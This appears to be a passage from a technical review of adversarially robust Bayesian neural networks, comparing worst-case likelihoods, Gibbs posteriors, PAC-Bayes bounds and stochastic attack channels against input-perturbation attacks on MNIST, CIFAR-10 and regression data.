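An earlier method, *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), alternated between using PGD to search for damaging inputs and adjusting a distribution over the weights. Liu's group reported better robustness than with ordinary adversarial training, which trains a single network on attacked inputs. Wicker's group object that networks trained on PGD examples may fail against other attacks, and that the method does not extend directly beyond Gaussian VI. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) re-examined the defence with 40 sampled networks and enough attack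 steps that adding more no longer raised the success rate. A random network needs this kind of test because an attack that works on one sample may not work on another.

Wicker and colleagues compared three kinds of training on MNIST at an l∞ radius of 0.1, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and five methods of approximate inference. With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy was zero for every method. Training on PGD examples raised accuracy under PGD to about 80% but left certified accuracy at zero. Training with the IBP bound gave similar accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy of up to 75%. The best certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 73%. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached about 50% at a radius of 1/255, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was around 60%.

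These results from 2021 were the first substantial certificates for the robust accuracy of BNNs. The PGD-trained networks may have been robust but hard to verify, so the results do not show that PGD training failed. On Fashion-MNIST, a tighter verifier certified more of these networks' predictions. The HMC comparison is also harder to interpret because the robust runs started from an already trained network, while the standard runs started from a random draw from the prior.

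Robust training also changed the networks' uncertainty. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the standard likelihood were more confident about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, than about ordinary test images. Training with the IBP bound reversed this for two of the three inference methods tested. The photographs were unaltered, so this result does not show how reliable the uncertainty would be under attack.

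### Probabilities that do not sum to one

Wicker and colleagues describe the robust likelihood as a well-defined probability because it averages over radii. The averaging is harmless, but the minimum inside it causes a problem because the worst input for "cat" usually differs from the worst input for "dog", so the calculation takes each class's probability at a different point.

For w′, the lowest probability of "cat" within the radius is 0.05, at the shifted image. The lowest probability of "dog" is also 0.05, at the original image. The robust likelihoods are therefore 0.275 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", which add up to 0.325. Unless a network's predictions are constant within the radius, its robust likelihoods generally sum to less than one.

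Dividing by the sum would fix this, but it would also weaken the penalty for instability. The value for w′ would rise from 0.275 to 0.85, and a photograph would multiply the odds in favour of w by only 1.12 instead of 3.5. Alternatively, we could assign the missing probability to a third outcome, "no valid label". Because no training image has this outcome, the posterior would stay the same. But w′ would then imply that two thirds of such photographs have no valid label, which is strange because every image in the data has one.

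### A posterior without a likelihood

Bayesian updating can also work with a loss that is not a probability. The standard posterior is the distribution ρ over parameters that minimises

E[ −log p(D | w) ] + KL(ρ ‖ prior)

where E averages over w drawn from ρ. If we replace the negative log-likelihood with another loss L(w), the minimiser becomes

ρ(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)) · p(w)

Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst-case loss for L and calls the result a robust posterior. The paper mentions that making the likelihood robust before normalising it would instead keep standard Bayesian inference, but the resulting loss is harder to compute.

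For linear regression with noise variance σ², let r = y − w · x be the prediction error. The worst l2 perturbation moves the input along the weight vector, in whichever direction makes the error larger. The loss, apart from a constant, is

(|r| + ε‖w‖)² / 2σ² = (r² + 2ε‖w‖·|r| + ε²‖w‖²) / 2σ²

The final term has the same form as the penalty from a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Summed over n examples, it matches a prior variance of σ² / (nε²) for each weight. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this variance is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.001 for 100,000, so the penalty on large weights grows with the number of examples. The paper derives similar formulas for other linear models, including the logistic loss above. In each case, it is enough to compare two perturbations, one in each direction along the weight vector.

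The measured gains were small. The experiments covered seven regression datasets with 5 to 11 features and used an l2 radius of 0.1 for both training and testing. With a prior variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features, the robust posterior had the lower adversarial loss on all seven. The largest reduction was from 1.254 to 1.218, on the abalone dataset, and the smallest was from 1.219 to 1.218. On unaltered inputs, the standard posterior was slightly better on five datasets.

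With a prior variance of 1/100, the standard posterior also had a slightly lower adversarial loss than the robust posterior on two datasets, although the differences were within the variation between runs. The paper nevertheless describes the robust posterior as consistently more robust. Its gains may be small because a regression with few features and a small perturbation radius gives an adversary little to exploit. These results are weak evidence about image classifiers, where the effects of thousands of tiny changes add up.

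### Bounds on adversarial loss

A PAC-Bayes bound can cover adversarial loss as well as ordinary loss, because the worst loss around an example is still a function of the parameters and that example. However, computing the bound requires the worst-case loss on the training set. A formula gives this loss for linear models, but an attack on a neural network may underestimate it.

*S2O* (2026) compares bounds for ordinary and robust classification by neural networks. One difference is that the robust bound replaces B, the limit on input size, with B + ε. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes a 2021 framework that estimates how stable a majority vote is under small perturbations. A BNN classifies in a similar way to a majority vote over sampled networks, but it averages their probabilities instead of counting votes.

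Sabanayagam and colleagues derive explicit bounds for linear regression. Let τ² be the prior variance of each weight, and let Z and Z_ε be the totals that normalise the standard and robust posteriors. With probability at least 1 − β over the training data, the expected adversarial loss is at most

standard posterior: (2/n) log(1/Z) + dε²τ² / (σ² − 2nε²τ²) + R

robust posterior: (1/n) log(1/Z_ε) + R

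The robust bound assumes the same radius in training and testing. The paper replaces Z_ε with a simpler expression, which loosens the bound slightly. R contains log(1/β)/n and a term for how much the loss varies.

Both bounds require the prior variance τ² to be below σ² / 2(v + ε²), where v is the mean squared length of the inputs. The bound for the standard posterior also requires 2nε²τ² to be less than σ², because otherwise an integral in the proof diverges. This limits the number of training examples, n. With the noise and prior variances from the paper's simulation (σ² = 1/9 and τ² = 0.01), a test radius of ε = 0.1 allows at most 555 examples. The proof fails for larger training sets, but this doesn't mean the standard posterior suddenly becomes vulnerable. The robust bound has no such limit.

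The condition on the prior also excludes the main experiments on real data. For d standardised features, v equals d, so a prior variance of 1/d satisfies the condition only if the noise variance is greater than 2, but a standardised target has a total variance of only 1. The paper checks its certificates on simulated data instead.

The bounds are also loose. The variation term in R does not shrink with more data, and it includes the length of the true weight vector, which is unknown outside a simulation. If the simulated inputs have a mean squared length of 1, this term alone is about 7.6 at a radius of 0.1, while the true weights have an adversarial loss of about 0.5. The paper also cautions against comparing the bounds for the two posteriors, since a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller loss.

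### Modelling the attacker

A worst-case loss assumes the attacker always finds the most damaging perturbation. In 2018, Ye and Zhu instead gave the attack a probability distribution, in a method called Bayesian Adversarial Learning that alternates between two random draws. The learner draws parameters with probability proportional to exp(−loss) times the prior, given the current perturbed data. The adversary then draws new perturbed data with probability proportional to exp(+loss), reduced by a penalty for large changes.

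In their unified framework, Arce and colleagues prove that these two rules do not come from a single joint distribution. The learner's rule requires the joint distribution to contain exp(−loss), while the adversary's requires exp(+loss). Both can hold only if the loss splits into one part that depends only on the parameters and another that depends only on the data, and a useful classifier's loss does not split this way. The method may still train robust networks, but its samples do not come from a valid posterior.

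Arce's group replace the game with a stochastic channel, p(x′ | x, w), which gives the probability that a clean input x arrives as x′. It may depend on the model's parameters, since the attacker may know them. They use the channel in two ways. The training-time form scores parameters by their average prediction over possible attacks:

p(y | x, w) = ∫ p(y | x′, w) · p(x′ | x, w) dx′

Multiplying these values together over the training set, and then by the prior, gives a robust posterior. After training, the model predicts in the same way as a standard BNN and takes no longer. If the channel always applies the worst perturbation, and we keep only the best parameter setting under a flat prior, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

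The VI version optimises the average logarithm of the prediction, because the logarithm of the average is harder to estimate. This makes the penalty harsher. If the correct label has probability 0.95 under half the attacks and 0.05 under the other half, the intended loss is 0.69, but the training loss is 1.52.

The test-time form leaves the standard posterior unchanged and averages predictions over clean inputs that could have produced the received input x′, weighting each candidate x by p(x′ | x, w). In practice, the candidates are training images. One version weights all posterior samples equally, and another gives more weight to samples that better explain the received input. If the channel is Gaussian noise, the model uses one parameter setting, and all clean inputs are equally likely beforehand, the method reduces to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input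 and combines the results.

The table gives results for a small convolutional BNN on MNIST at an l2 radius of 2. Accuracies are percentages, and the attack is PGD with 50 steps.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 16.3 |
| One-step attacks in training | 87 | 14 | 14.9 |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96 | 67 | 3.6 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 | 2.9 |
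| Attacks from a trained generator | 96 | 60 | 4.6 |
| Test time, equal weights | 87 | 77 | 10.7 |
| Test time, updated weights | 89 | 81 | 4.1 |

The training-time defences in the table used a mix of clean and attacked images. Training only on noisy one-step attacks cut accuracy on clean images to 84%, and training only on generated attacks cut it to 59%. The mixture defence was trained with a radius of 1, so its 70% accuracy at a radius of 2 shows some protection against larger attacks than those it was trained on.

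The defended networks look worse when measured by log loss. A model that gave each digit a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.3, lower than every figure in the last column. The defended networks are often right under attack, but they are still very confident when they are wrong.

The comparison also does not show that a stochastic channel beats strong adversarial training, because the baseline in the second row used one-step attacks, whereas the method of Mądry's group uses several steps of PGD. All the tests used gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking may explain the high accuracy of the test-time defences. On Californian house prices, the mixture defence did worse than no defence, with a typical error of 0.52 under PGD, compared with 0.43 for the undefended network.

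The experiments also don't match the theory. The formal channel depends on the input and the parameters, but the attacks in training also used the correct label, either to compute the loss gradient or as an input to the generator. When each possible label leads to a different attack, the probabilities in the integral need not sum to one, which is also a problem for the robust likelihood.

### Worst case or average attack

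Wicker and colleagues rightly criticise Ye and Zhu's method for using a distribution over attacks, which does not protect against the worst case. Arce's group are also right that worst-case training ignores uncertainty about the attacker and ties the defence to one specific threat.

Averaging the likelihood over attacks drawn from the channel can hide a rare failure. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 under 999 of 1,000 attacks and 0.05 under the remaining one. That failure lowers the average likelihood by less than 0.1%, but an adversary who knows the network can use the successful attack every time. Random noise is an especially weak channel. In the problem with 1,001 features, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every feature typically changes the log-odds of the true weights by 1.5, while an adversary with a radius of 0.2 can change them by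 40.8.

A distribution can still be very effective if it includes the damaging attack. Suppose a defender with the test-time form believes that half of all inputs arrive unaltered and the other half have every feature shifted by 0.2 against the true class. High values of the weak features could then come from either an unaltered input in class +1 or an attacked input in class −1. The classifier has to use the strong feature to tell these apart, and it is right about 97% of the time on both unaltered and attacked inputs. Even if the defender thinks only 1% of inputs are attacked, accuracy on attacked inputs is about 76%, compared with 4.4% for the standard posterior. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays at about 99.9%.

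This result depends on the defender knowing the form of the attack. The worst-case approach needs only a radius and a distance measure, and with a sound bound it covers every perturbation within that radius, including those from unknown attacks. But it does not account for attacks being rare, even when this is known, and its guarantee covers only the inputs checked. Training with a worst-case loss does not certify new inputs, so Wicker and colleagues certify each test input separately after training.

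### Choosing the radius

Both approaches need an assumption about how far an attacker can move an input. In the problem with 1,001 features, we can calculate the best linear classifier for any l∞ radius. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the actual radius differs from the one assumed in training.

| Radius assumed in training | No attack | Attack at 0.05 | Attack at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
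| 0 | 99.99 | 99.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 99.98 | 99.4 | 27.6 |
| 0.2 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.4 |

Assuming too large a radius loses about two percentage points here, while assuming too small a radius can be disastrous. Too large a radius could be the worse mistake on a problem where perturbations of that size change the true class, because the model would then have to ignore real differences.

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst-case value of a decision can never rise as the perturbation radius grows. A radius that is too small can therefore make a decision look safer than it is. The paper leaves the choice of radius to the user, such as a doctor who knows how much a cholesterol reading might vary. For photographs, no comparable expert can set the radius, and researchers usually adopt a standard one to compare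 results.

### Accuracy and computation

The robust BNNs can be compared with ordinary networks that were adversarially trained. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten of these from a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at an l∞ radius of 8/255. The highest is from a 2023 model by Wang's group. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model from that group fifth, so the best results are probably a little higher.

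*VanillaBench* (2026) examines how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. The robust networks it selected had 27% to 64% robust accuracy at this radius and 82% to 94% clean accuracy, while its ordinary reference network had 99.44% clean accuracy. A substantial gap remained between networks with the same architecture. The loss does not occur under every threat model, since some networks trained for l2 perturbations matched or exceeded the reference on clean images.

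In tests by Feng's group, standard BNNs had about 5% accuracy at the same radius of 8/255. Training single networks on attacked images therefore improves robustness greatly without any posterior, whereas averaging over a standard posterior gave almost no improvement. The robust BNN of Wicker and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, but at a radius of 1/255. A certificate is stronger evidence than surviving an attack, so the figures are not directly comparable. None of the three methods was compared with a single network trained equally hard against the same attacks, so we do not know how much averaging adds to robust training.

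The extra computation depends on whether the defence operates during training or at prediction time. In the MNIST experiments by Arce's group, the mixture defence roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds, and did not slow predictions. The test-time defence with updated weights increased the time per prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to almost 2.5 seconds, even with only five posterior samples and 100 candidate images. For regression problems with few features, predictions with the test-time defence took only about five times as long as without it.

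### Whether the result is still a belief

A standard posterior describes which parameter settings probably produced the labels. A posterior built from worst-case loss does not have this meaning, and with enough data it can put nearly all its probability on false parameters. In the problem with 1,001 features, it converges to a weight of 3.6 for the strong feature and zero for the others, although the true weights are 4 and 0.2. Its probabilities for natural inputs are also slightly wrong. When the strong feature is 1, the model gives class +1 a probability of 97.3%, but 98.2% of natural inputs with that value belong to class +1. The proofs that Bayesian predictions are optimal and calibrated on average do not apply to this posterior.

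The spread of a Gibbs posterior is also harder to interpret. A likelihood has a fixed scale because it is a probability, but doubling an arbitrary loss gives an equally valid Gibbs posterior that is narrower. Disagreement between its samples therefore depends partly on the chosen scale, which matters if we use that disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Sabanayagam and colleagues leave the loss at its natural scale, but the theory does not require this.

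The training-time channel has a probabilistic interpretation, but it treats the label as depending on the input after an attacker has altered it, whereas in an actual evasion attack the label belongs to the original object. The test-time form models this order correctly. If its channel and its model of clean inputs are accurate, its output is an ordinary Bayesian belief about the label that accounts for possible tampering. However, it is the slowest of the methods and needs the probability of each possible alteration, which is unavailable for many realistic attacks.

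We could instead keep the standard posterior and consider the worst case only when making a decision, as Harikumar and colleagues do. They choose the action whose worst outcome within the radius is best, for example a treatment that works nearly as well if a patient's measurements change. This can help when some actions are less sensitive than others. In the problem with 1,001 features, however, an adversary can lower the log-odds of either label by the same 40.8, so the rule picks the same label as before. A classifier that abstained unless its label was safe throughout the radius would abstain on about 96% of unaltered inputs. We can therefore use the decision rule to detect that the standard posterior's predictions are fragile, but not to make them accurate under attack.
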